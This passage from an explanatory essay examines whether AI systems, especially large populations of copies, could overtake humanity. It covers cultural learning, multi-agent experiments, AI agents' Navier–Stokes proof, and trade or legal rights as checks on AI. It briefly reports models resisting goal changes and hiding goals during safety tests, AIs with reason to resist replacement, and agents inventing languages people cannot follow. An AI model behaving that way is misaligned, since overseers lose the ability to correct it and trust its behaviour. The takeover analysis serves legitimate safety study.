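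In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky answers the essay almost line by line. Chollet argues that intelligence comes from culture, citing children who grew up without human company and never learned to speak. Yudkowsky replies that the visual part of the brain also fails to develop properly without light, but it doesn't follow that light contains the instructions for seeing. Evolution had no reason to build a brain that could develop without something that was always present. This seems right, so we can't infer from children's need for culture how much of their intelligence comes from it.

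Chollet also argues that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same design, so even von Neumann's career is a poor guide to what a brain a hundred times larger and a million times as fast could do. Grace doubts that people are so alike. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while the gap between random moves and amateur play may be 400 to 2,800 points. But practice explains much of the difference between chess players, and no comparison among people covers minds as large as those Yudkowsky describes. Yudkowsky is right that human geniuses do not mark an upper limit, though this doesn't show that larger minds would gain power.

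Yudkowsky's main counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go. Human skill at Go is a clear case of cumulative culture, since masters learn from each other and from a huge collection of recorded games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself for three days, and became far better than any human. He asks why an AI could not overtake human knowledge of how to do science in the same way.

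One reason is that a computer can play out a game of Go almost instantly and can always determine who won. AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games in those three days, which would take a person more than 1,300 years at ten games a day. Most scientific experiments can't be run that fast. AlphaGo Zero also built up experience over many rounds of play, keeping what worked, much as a human culture does. It is therefore weak evidence that individual intelligence beats culture, but good evidence that a machine can accumulate knowledge as a culture does, and do so very quickly, where tests take little time and effort.

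Yudkowsky also cites a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves on an internet forum with the help of four strong players. He blames their loss on the slowness of human speech, which makes it hard to combine thousands of brains into one good player. The match is a fair example of how little extra minds can add. But Kasparov had learned from generations of chess players, and the crowd chose its moves by voting, which is not how cumulative culture works.

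Chollet writes that brains were never an important bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times as fast, progress might be 50 times as fast, even without new physical experiments. If researchers never think and wait at the same time, a gain that large would require waiting to take up only about 2 percent of their time now. Yudkowsky, however, expects the faster researchers to run smaller experiments so that they wait less. Cotra estimates that researchers must get about ten times as much done to double the rate of AI progress. If that relation held for larger increases, getting 1,000 times as much done would make progress only about eight times as fast.

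Chollet is right that no single brain produced modern technology, but his conclusion depends on AI being as limited as people are in sharing knowledge. Yudkowsky notes that every newborn human has to learn from the beginning, whereas computers can copy knowledge directly.

### Intelligence or power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the important question is about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and that comparing the intelligence of species is the wrong place to start. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate. Measured by power, people today are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

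Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI should be compared with people who use AI, because human intelligence includes the ability to adopt new tools. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it. Machines beat people where speed is decisive, as in chess, but the authors think few real-world tasks are like that. In a nuclear reactor, for example, people build narrow automatic tools for the parts that need fast reactions and keep control of the whole system.

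As a test, "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has improved so much at both since 2025 that both predictions may turn out to be wrong.

The argument's own chess example is also a problem for it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person teamed with a chess program can hardly do better than let it choose every move. If other work became like chess in this way, "people with AI" would mean people who own AI that does the thinking. People might still be in charge, but through laws, passwords and property rather than by contributing to the thinking. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly rely on such controls. They expect AI to become increasingly capable, and they want to stop capable systems from acquiring too much power.

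### One culture can displace another

The British colonization of Tasmania showed that one society can overpower another without having better brains. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gave another example in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Joseph Henrich*, 2025). The Inuit spread from northern Alaska to Greenland and replaced an earlier people called the Dorset. The Inuit had bows, dog sleds, whaling boats, and customs that kept distant groups in touch. Henrich thinks the Dorset had probably lost some of their own technology as they spread out and their languages drifted apart.

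Henrich says the Inuit exterminated the Dorset, though archaeologists disagree about how much contact the two peoples had. If he is roughly right, the existence claim still holds, but for societies instead of individual minds. The question for AI is then whether a group of AI systems could build up knowledge and organise itself better than people can.

Grace raises the cultural explanation as an objection, but her best guess is that it may put AI in an even better position to compete with people than the usual argument from individual intelligence does. AI systems can probably extract information from what humanity has recorded, and coordinate with each other, more easily than people can.

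Ngo reached a similar view through a different argument. In *AGI safety from first principles*, he argues that human-level AI could become superintelligent partly by being duplicated and by its copies learning from each other. Because copying an AI is so easy and useful, he expects superintelligence to be a group by default. Bostrom had already named this possibility in 2014 and, according to the reference entry *Collective superintelligence*, defined it as a large number of smaller minds whose overall performance vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system, so no member of the group has to be a genius.

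AI also starts with much of humanity's written record. *Limits to Learning* compares language models' initial training on enormous amounts of text with how people learn by imitating what others have worked out. A person spends about twenty years learning a small part of what is in the libraries and then has to earn a living, whereas an AI can absorb far more of it before it begins work. One unsettled limit is know-how that nobody has written down. Grace gives the example of a factory owner, who benefits from the designers' decisions without necessarily knowing what they were.

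### Henrich's equation applied to AI

Henrich's model of how populations gain and lose skills gives a rough way to compare these advantages. The change in average skill per round of learning is

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

where α is the loss in copying, β is how widely the learners' results vary, N is the number of learners, and ε is about 0.577. In a human population, a round is one generation, or about 25 years. The values of α and β for AI below are invented, since nobody has measured them, and the units of skill have no meaning outside the model. They are useful only for comparing one row with another.

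| Population | α | β | Length of a round | Gain per round | Gain in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 7 | 1 | 25 years | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 AI copies | 0 | 1 | 25 years | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 1,000,000 AI copies | 0 | 1 | 25 years | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| 1,000,000 nearly identical copies | 0 | 0.1 | 25 years | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 AI copies | 0 | 1 | 1 month | 7.5 | 2,200 |
| 1,000 AI copies | 0 | 1 | 1 day | 7.5 | 68,000 |

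Copying an AI's files copies its skills exactly, so the copying loss, α, could be very close to zero. Removing that loss makes the gain per round about 15 times as large for a population of 1,000. It would also let AI keep skills that are too hard for a small human group to maintain.

Combining what several copies have learned is harder. In Henrich's model, everybody copies the best performer, and whatever the others discovered is lost. If one AI has become good at chemistry and another at law, copying either one's files does not produce an AI good at both. The two can write notes for each other, but notes usually capture less than the skill itself. Developers can also train a system on the records of both, which takes time and may work imperfectly.

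In the equation, increasing the number of AI copies from 1,000 to 1,000,000 makes the gain in skill per round only 1.9 times as large, because skill depends on the logarithm of the number of copies. The Kasparov match fits this pattern. But the equation covers a single skill, and a population that combines many different inventions may benefit much more from its size.

Running more copies also takes computing power that developers could use in other ways. *AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) describes a possible trade-off in training between making each AI more intelligent and running more copies so that they learn to cooperate on a larger scale. If extra computing power could shorten each round or make each system's attempts more inventive, the equation suggests that either use would often be better than running more copies.

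A population of AI copies could do badly for lack of variety. If β falls from 1 to 0.1, a million copies make less progress per round than a thousand varied learners, and it would take about 10³² copies to catch up. If the copies are exactly alike and always do the same thing, β is zero and they learn nothing, however many there are.

Henrich has a similar worry. He told Patel that AI could greatly enlarge the collective brain, but that many human innovations began as copying mistakes. Wars, epidemics and bad weather also force societies to try new things, so a population of AI systems might be too uniform and too sheltered to innovate in these ways. He is unsure whether an AI would have thought of some institutions that cultural evolution produced by accident, such as the small families he believes helped Europe to industrialise. He also asks what will happen when developers run out of human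 data to train on.

Patel answered that AI could try more variations than people can. A company can't reliably copy the culture of a successful rival, or even keep its own as employees leave. If all the employees were AI systems, someone could copy the whole organisation a thousand times, change something in each copy and see which did best. Henrich warned that an organisation preserved exactly might no longer suit the world ten years later, but agreed that keeping many different versions could solve this problem.

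Patel seems right that the lack of variety is fixable in principle. In people, the same imperfect learning produces both the losses and the lucky improvements, so it is hard to have one without the other. AI developers could encourage variety while the systems look for a better method, then copy the best one exactly. This works only if developers can tell which method is best, and if the variations go beyond what one model would produce anyway, since a thousand copies with different instructions may still share the same blind spots.

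**Contact.** N counts only learners who can copy the same best performer. If a million copies of an AI work for separate companies and none can share what it learns, each is a population of one, and its average gain per round is 0.6 instead of 14.4. Henrich worries that AI systems might lack the chance meetings that help people innovate. He points to research which found that Silicon Valley companies cite each other's patents more when their employees visit the same coffee shops. Patel replies that future AI systems could in effect meet everybody at once, and that people would seem to them as isolated as the Tasmanians.

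Software can also arrange random meetings easily, so a lack of chance encounters is probably a small problem. Poor cooperation between copies would be a larger one. *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, a summary of Ngo's argument, notes that replication helps only if the copies can coordinate well enough to get something done. Ngo also points out that developers could encourage or discourage detailed communication between AI systems during training, so contact is one of the few features in the list that people could deliberately limit.

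Speed makes by far the largest difference. Cutting a round from 25 years to a day gives about 9,000 times as many rounds in the same period. AI systems also don't die of old age, so they need not spend decades training replacements. Training a leading model still takes months, but systems that are already running can pass written results to each other within minutes. But when the world changes quickly, much of what older generations know goes out of date, and a population that never loses its old members has to find another way to drop old habits.

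**Access to the physical world.** Nobody can tell which new drug is best without testing it. If each round needs a month-long experiment, 25 years allow 300 rounds instead of 9,000. If each experiment takes a year, they allow only 25. An AI population could run many experiments at once, but it would need laboratories, materials and people or robots to do the work. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that could design proteins to order might build its own biological machines and stop depending on the human economy. The AI would still need somebody's laboratory to make the first machines, and probably several attempts.

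The equation also allows skill to rise forever, but real skills run into limits, which Grace calls a lack of headroom. Forks can hardly be improved, for example, and the atmosphere is too chaotic for even a perfect forecaster to predict the weather much further ahead than we do now. The 68,000 in the last row is therefore not a forecast. But the human row is so far below the others that AI could lose most of its advantage to slow experiments and still learn much faster than people.

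### Which AI the objection covers

The cultural objection works well against a single AI that is slightly better than the best human scientists. It would be like von Neumann at the Manhattan Project, useful and perhaps very important, but still dependent on thousands of other people. It would have little chance of overpowering humanity by itself unless its advantage lay in a field where one mind can outdo everyone. Stories in which a lone machine becomes somewhat cleverer than its makers and takes over within days need further explanation, such as very fast self-improvement.

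The objection is weak against a large, fast and well-connected population of AI systems with enough variety among them. Such a population would have the features that explain human success on the cultural account, most of them to a greater degree. Grace makes the same distinction in terms of total mental work. AI systems that together are slightly more capable than von Neumann probably can't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million modern civilizations probably can. Nobody knows how much capability between these extremes would be enough.

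A single slightly superhuman AI could quickly become a society of many. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just trained its first such system probably already has the computers to run a great many copies. The copies would still have to divide up work, check results and find out which of them was right before they formed a working society, but the developer would not have to wait for a population to grow, as human societies did.

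The outcome would then depend largely on who could use what the AI population learned. As long as AI systems sell their work and publish their discoveries, human society becomes more powerful along with them, as Grace expects, and as Narayanan and Kapoor do too. An AI population that kept its best methods to itself would be more like the Inuit among the Dorset. People could also fall behind without any secrecy, if AI systems published all their discoveries but in such volume, and so quickly, that only other AI systems could use them.

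## Do groups of AI systems build up knowledge as human societies do?

AI systems already use a great deal of human knowledge, and large groups of them can sometimes work together on one problem with impressive results. They are less reliable at preserving what they learn for later agents and models to build on. Human societies do all three, so whether AI systems could become a rival society depends partly on whether they can too.

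### Libraries or societies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that large models are like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered, and that it is a mistake to think of them as intelligent agents. A language model condenses a huge body of text, much as a market price condenses detail about supply and demand into one number. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. If that is all a model does, the comparison with a second species fails, because the model, like a library, does not compete with the people who use it.

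Farrell and colleagues accepted that some future AI could be an agent, but they did not expect larger models to become agents, because they thought the models only generate text and images and have no conception of truth. This argument looks less convincing now that developers train models on problems with checkable answers and give them tools. Such systems have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. Farrell and colleagues' description is still accurate about where most of a model's knowledge comes from.

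James Evans, who co-wrote that article, has since co-written a much bolder one, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. In it, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing and law, rather than from better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents. They think the idea of a single superintelligent machine leads to policies against something that may never exist.

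Part of their evidence is that a single model seems to reason better when it argues with itself. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models built on the same base models. They then used another AI model to look for signs of conversation in the written reasoning. Allowing for the length of that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask itself questions and answer them, and 21 points more likely to switch points of view. The differences for QwQ-32B were 46 and 38 points.

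The team also tested cause and effect in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 by altering a pattern of internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. In separate experiments, self-questioning began to appear in small models' output during training, even though the researchers rewarded only correct, properly formatted answers.

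The effect is large but is weak evidence for a society inside the model. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its work much more often, which would help whether or not the checking resembled a conversation. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern raised accuracy only about four points more than strengthening one unrelated to conversation. The imagined speakers also share one model's knowledge, whereas people in a society know different things. The study is not independent support for the essay, since Evans and Agüera y Arcas worked on both.

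Petter Holme, who studies networks, admires Evans's work but doubts the essay's conclusion. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, Holme writes that groups can also be collectively stupid, and that academic science seems to give diminishing returns. If collective intelligence and collective stupidity now roughly cancel out, AI systems that learned from human society might not get further than people have. Holme also distrusts analogies with human society, because companies may soon develop AI in ways that no longer resemble it, and warns that people with vested interests tend to promise breakthroughs. Evans and both co-authors of the essay are affiliated with Google.

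AI systems have already beaten the best human results on many mathematical problems. But Holme's distrust of analogies is a good reason to study groups of AI systems directly, and several teams have done so.

### More agents, less variety

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in steps and can use tools. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team and task, giving each the same computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Extra agents also tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent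 of the time.

Mistakes also spread within groups of AI systems. Teams whose members worked separately, with nobody checking their results, amplified errors 17.2-fold, while teams with a coordinator who checked the work amplified them 4.4-fold. These figures may not apply to other work, since the study's statistical model explained only about 37 percent of the variation in performance.

Another problem is that copies of one model tend to give the same answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (LLM stands for large language model), measure this with a formula from survey statistics:

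N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of agents, and ρ measures how closely their answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. N_eff is the number of independent agents that would provide as much information as the N agents. If ρ is 0.5, thirty agents provide as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and a million provide as much as 2.

In one experiment, up to 30 copies of a small model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own twice. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 debating agents were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. On arithmetic word problems they were equivalent to 1.8, compared with about six when the agents reconsidered their answers without seeing anyone else's. Some agreement is harmless, since agents that know the answer should agree, but the agents also tended to be wrong on the same questions.

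Debate did make the answers to the word problems more accurate, but agents that read irrelevant text instead of their peers' answers improved about as much, so the benefit seems to have come from reconsidering the problems. Of the changes that Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing models from different developers raised the limit on effective team size. This gives some support to Henrich's worry that a population of AI systems might be too uniform, at least for small models that answer short questions.

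Larger teams also spend more effort on coordination. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026), doubling a team of o3-mini agents from 10 to 20 raised its total output from about 103 to 187, but efficiency per agent fell from 95 to 47 percent. The efficiency of o3, a larger model, fell from 45 to 18 percent. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that teams left to organise themselves produced conflicting versions of shared work and lost time exchanging messages and waiting for slow members. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) proposes specialised roles, limits on who talks to whom, and a coordinator who combines the results, all of which are familiar from human offices.

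These problems make the number of agents alone a poor guide to what a group can do, but they don't make large AI teams useless. Human organisations have the same problems and still achieve things that no individual could.

### Notes for the next agent

Copying an AI's files preserves its skills exactly, but usually not what it has found out during a task. That knowledge is in the record of its work, which the AI often has to summarize when the record gets too long or another agent takes over. Cumulative culture depends on how much of the knowledge these summaries keep.

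*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the agents had to discover. In one condition, a single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played once each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The starting situation changed every time, so a note was useful only if it stated general rules. The rules fit into 300 characters, and agents given them by the game's designer nearly always did well.

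All six models learned less in the chain than a single agent did alone. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did on its fourth attempt, and for the other two the chain did worse. The chain lost between 19 and 48 percent of what a single agent gained from experience.

To find out why, Liu varied what the agents could read. These are the average scores out of five for one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in the later attempts at the ten games where its chains lost the most.

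| How knowledge passed from one attempt to the next | Score |
|---|---|
| Short note, written from the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| Short note, written from the full record of all attempts so far | 3.47 |
| Full record, with no note | 4.29 |
| No handover, because one agent played every time | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played every time, so changing agents caused no loss. Condensing the full record into one short note lowered the score by about 0.8 points. Writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.8 points, or 70 percent of the total loss. That share was 82 percent for the more capable GPT-6 Astra but only 40 percent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also worse at summarising a full record.

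Liu attributes the loss to the writers' incomplete understanding, since some rules become clear only after several attempts. An agent that has seen one attempt does not know which odd details matter, so it leaves them out, and the next agent cannot compare them with its own experience. In GPT-6.1 Sol's chains, a correctly stated rule was repeated in the next note 89 percent of the time, but a rule missing from one note appeared in the next only 14 percent of the time. Telling the agents to write better notes hardly helped.

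The students in the wheel experiment could improve a design without understanding it because they saw the wheels. Liu's agents received only a description and had to apply it to a new situation, so they could not copy what they did not understand. In a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, chains of people who left messages about unfamiliar video games learned almost as fast as individuals who kept playing. Many of Liu's games were too hard to work out in one attempt, so the difference in results does not show that people are better than AI agents at passing on knowledge through messages.

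As in the threshold calculation, slightly better communication may matter a great deal. In the model of *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025), a fraction of a bit (one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer) can decide whether knowledge keeps growing over generations or levels off. AI developers also have a remedy that most human societies lacked, since computers can store the whole record cheaply, but a long project produces more text than any agent can read.

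Other experiments have produced something closer to traditions. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented languages and passed some of them on to new agents, including weaker models that could not have built such a language themselves. People may be unable to follow what agents say in these languages, which is a safety concern. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes simulated societies whose agents built on one another's creations and set up institutions, but only when the environment, the agents' mental limits and their shared records suited one another. Otherwise the societies collapsed or stopped developing.

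### Gains that outlast a run

A public record can keep what agents have learned available after they finish a task. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents work on open problems in mathematics. Agents can download the best solutions so far, test their own with a public checking program and discuss ideas in a forum. Between March and May 2026, agents on the site beat the best known results on 11 of 15 problems.

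The most impressive result concerns the kissing number, the greatest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In eleven dimensions, the best known arrangement had 582 spheres for about 40 years, until a mathematician found one with 592 and an AI system found one with 593. On EinsteinArena, one agent posted a promising arrangement of 594 in which some spheres overlapped slightly. Others reduced the overlaps, and an agent called KawaiiCorgi noticed that many of the numbers describing the arrangement were almost whole numbers and produced a valid arrangement by making them exactly whole. The researchers then had agents extend the method to reach 604 spheres.

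This resembles human cumulative culture quite closely, since different agents improved a shared solution over many separate runs. But some other gains were tiny, such as a rise from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255 on a circle-packing problem. People also chose the problems and repeatedly had to strengthen the checking programs to keep out invalid solutions. Bianchi and colleagues do not yet know whether the approach will work in fields where checking is harder.

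EinsteinArena keeps knowledge outside the agents, much as a library does for people. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) tests a way of storing it in the models. A group of different models proposes solutions, keeps only those that every peer accepts, and trains on them. Performance on four sets of reasoning problems rose over repeated cycles. If this works on a large scale, later models could inherit their predecessors' discoveries without reading about them, though they would also inherit any mistake that all the peers had missed.

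### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly must stay smooth, or whether the equations can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite within a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to this and six other problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof, found by AI agents, that the equations can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

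On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open prize problems and some easier ones. The agents could run programs, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Nearly 100 of them took about 50 hours to prove that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can blow up even without an outside force. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof.

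The researchers also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Metz, in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, quotes one of them, Dan Roberts, who compared the team's role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups". The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished some 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an OpenAI estimate that the computing cost several million dollars.

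While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (fragments of words). That is roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so they probably did most of their thinking separately and shared only a small part of it. An agent that could read a million tokens at a time would need 130,000 batches to read everything, so someone had to choose what to pass on. The researchers used an AI tool to help them choose what to pass between groups.

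It is hard to tell how much the size of the group mattered without a comparison to a few agents given the same computing budget. OpenAI was also using a new model, significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and switched to a further-trained version partway through. The Euler proof needed only about 100 agents, which suggests that the model's ability explains much of the success.

The agents also depended on human ideas. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof relied heavily on a strategy that Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba had been developing since 2021, when most specialists were using computer simulations. The two mathematicians combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a new solution that blows up. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, but only with an outside force that was not smooth. The prize requires a smooth force,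 so making it smooth was the main step left.

Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, were using AI to take the same step. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, they announced a proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method, but its Euler proof was quite different.

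OpenAI admits that rumours of a solution prompted its effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out.

The agents could have found the method without a leak. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their work, the agents had a copy of the internet, and OpenAI had given separate groups every official version of the problem, including those that allow an outside force. This does not prove they found it that way. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, its agents built on a human strategy, and a rumour about human work had led the company to think the problem might be within reach.

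Human mathematicians normally share this dependence, and Buckmaster and Alpöge started from the same papers. The agents took a human strategy and, within four days, supplied a step that its inventors had not managed. They did this without a separate culture of their own. If AI systems can start from the most advanced human work in a field, they could overtake people there without repeating the thousands of years of work behind it.

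Mathematicians and later AI models can now study the proof, but the mathematician Terence Tao worries that people will learn less from it than from finding one themselves. In Metz's report, he compares OpenAI to a guide who shows hikers one path to a hidden waterfall, after which they spend less time looking for others. A record of the failed attempts might help, and much of it is probably in the agents' 2.7 million messages. Whether later mathematicians or models learn anything from the messages depends on what OpenAI does with them.

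## How does humanity's position towards AI differ from the animals' position towards us?

People design AI, talk to it and run the power stations it needs, whereas gorillas did not design humans and cannot negotiate with them. Even an AI far more capable than people would therefore start from a different position than humans did. Some of these differences could keep AI from becoming dominant, while others would only affect how a dominant AI treated people.

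### The first move

After comparing humans to gorillas, Bostrom notes that humans have one advantage: "we get to make the first move." AI developers can choose what to build, train it, test it and switch it off, whereas the ancestors of gorillas could not influence what early humans would want.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks this advantage should be enough. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) accepts that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that had decided to exterminate them, but expects them to prevent it from forming that goal. The ability to act in the world comes in degrees. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but it could not plan anything outside the game, and people switched it off afterwards. If AI systems become capable agents gradually, Agar expects the early ones to pursue bad goals clumsily, so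 that people will notice and correct them, much as parents correct children. He also expects other AI systems to help restrain any that go wrong.

Fixing an AI's faults this way only works if they show up while it is still too weak to do much harm. An AI that can tell when people are testing it may behave well until the tests end. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites experiments in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals or hid those goals during safety tests. Agar also expected programmers to rewrite the offending lines of code, but modern AI systems are huge networks of numbers adjusted by training, with no such lines to rewrite. Stiennon (2026), a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, writes that current methods of alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) do not fully work, and doubts that developers will fix them in time.

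Competition is another problem, because many companies are deciding at once what AI to build. Yudkowsky argues that if OpenAI stopped at a safe, unambitious system, Meta or a dozen start-ups would keep going. He proposes an international treaty to shut down the development of superintelligence everywhere.

People once had a similar advantage over wolves, and over thousands of years they bred dogs that mostly do what people want. But the breeders were always in charge and could get rid of their failures. People may have that control over AI only at the beginning. Moving first is still the most important difference, because it is the only one that could prevent a rival from existing.

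### Trade with ants

People who hope that powerful AI will trade with humans instead of killing them often hear the reply that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this reply wrongly assumes that ants have nothing useful to offer. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, chase pests off crops, look for leaks inside walls, and stay out of kitchens. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that they would clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, while human cleaners in the United States charge about $35 an hour.

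Nobody can take ants' work by force, since killing the ants yields only dirt and crumbs. People don't trade for it because they cannot tell ants what they want or what they would give in return. An ant may also be unable to remember a promise for five minutes.

AI can communicate with people, so a lack of communication would not prevent trade. Grace points out that simple deals need few ideas, even if a superintelligence might have many that no person could follow. Telling ants "go over there and we won't kill you" would already be useful. Some monkeys even trade with people. Macaques at the Uluwatu temple in Bali steal tourists' phones and glasses and return them for food.

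The macaques still live only where people let them, so trade doesn't prevent dominance. Grace also accepts that AI may eventually do everything people can do, which would make people less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us.

### When trade protects the weaker side

Even people who are worse than AI at everything might have something to sell. This follows from the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky illustrates with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 extra buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours. Both save time, even though Freedonia makes both products faster.

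The example takes for granted that the Sylvanians stay alive and keep their land. A selfish stronger party has reason to trade instead of taking what it wants only if

V > R − C

The stronger side does better by trading with the weaker side than by taking its land and energy only if the gains from trade exceed the value of that land and energy minus what the stronger side would lose in taking them. Ricardo's law implies that the gains from trade are above zero, but not that they are large enough to meet this condition.

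Yudkowsky's examples are horses and Native Americans. Tractors and cars made most working horses worth less than their feed, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. European settlers often wanted Native American land more than they wanted anything its owners could sell. The forum post *why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that the theory of comparative advantage predicts mutual benefit only under certain conditions, which probably would not hold with a superintelligence.

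Laws might make peaceful trade more attractive. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, note that AI systems are legally the property of companies. A company would rather replace an AI that shares 40 percent of its goals with one that shares 80 percent. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist, and people who expect resistance have a reason to act first.

Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

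Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue, as corporations can. People could then sell an AI computing time in return for, say, a cancer cure. If the prospect of such trade raises the value of mutual peace from 3 to 7 for each side, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, which is still worth only 5. But attacking remains the best response to an attack, so in this example trade makes peace stable without guaranteeing it. If human work loses its value and trade adds less than 2 for the AI, the AI again does better by attacking.

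Other legal measures look weaker. A promise not to destroy each other is unenforceable because the destroyed side could not sue. Threats of punishment do little to deter an AI that already expects people to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein think people will have something to sell for longer than many expect. That may be true, but people would still need to offer more than an AI could gain by taking their resources. Bargaining could therefore reduce the chance of AI dominance while people are useful and able to defend themselves, but later it could at most improve the terms of that dominance.

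### Power stations and chip factories

Today's AI could not survive without people to keep its computers running. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes the point at which AI systems, with their own robots, mines and factories, could keep making copies of themselves even if every human died. An AI that killed everyone before then would also destroy itself.

In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that current AI depends on tens of millions of people, and thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

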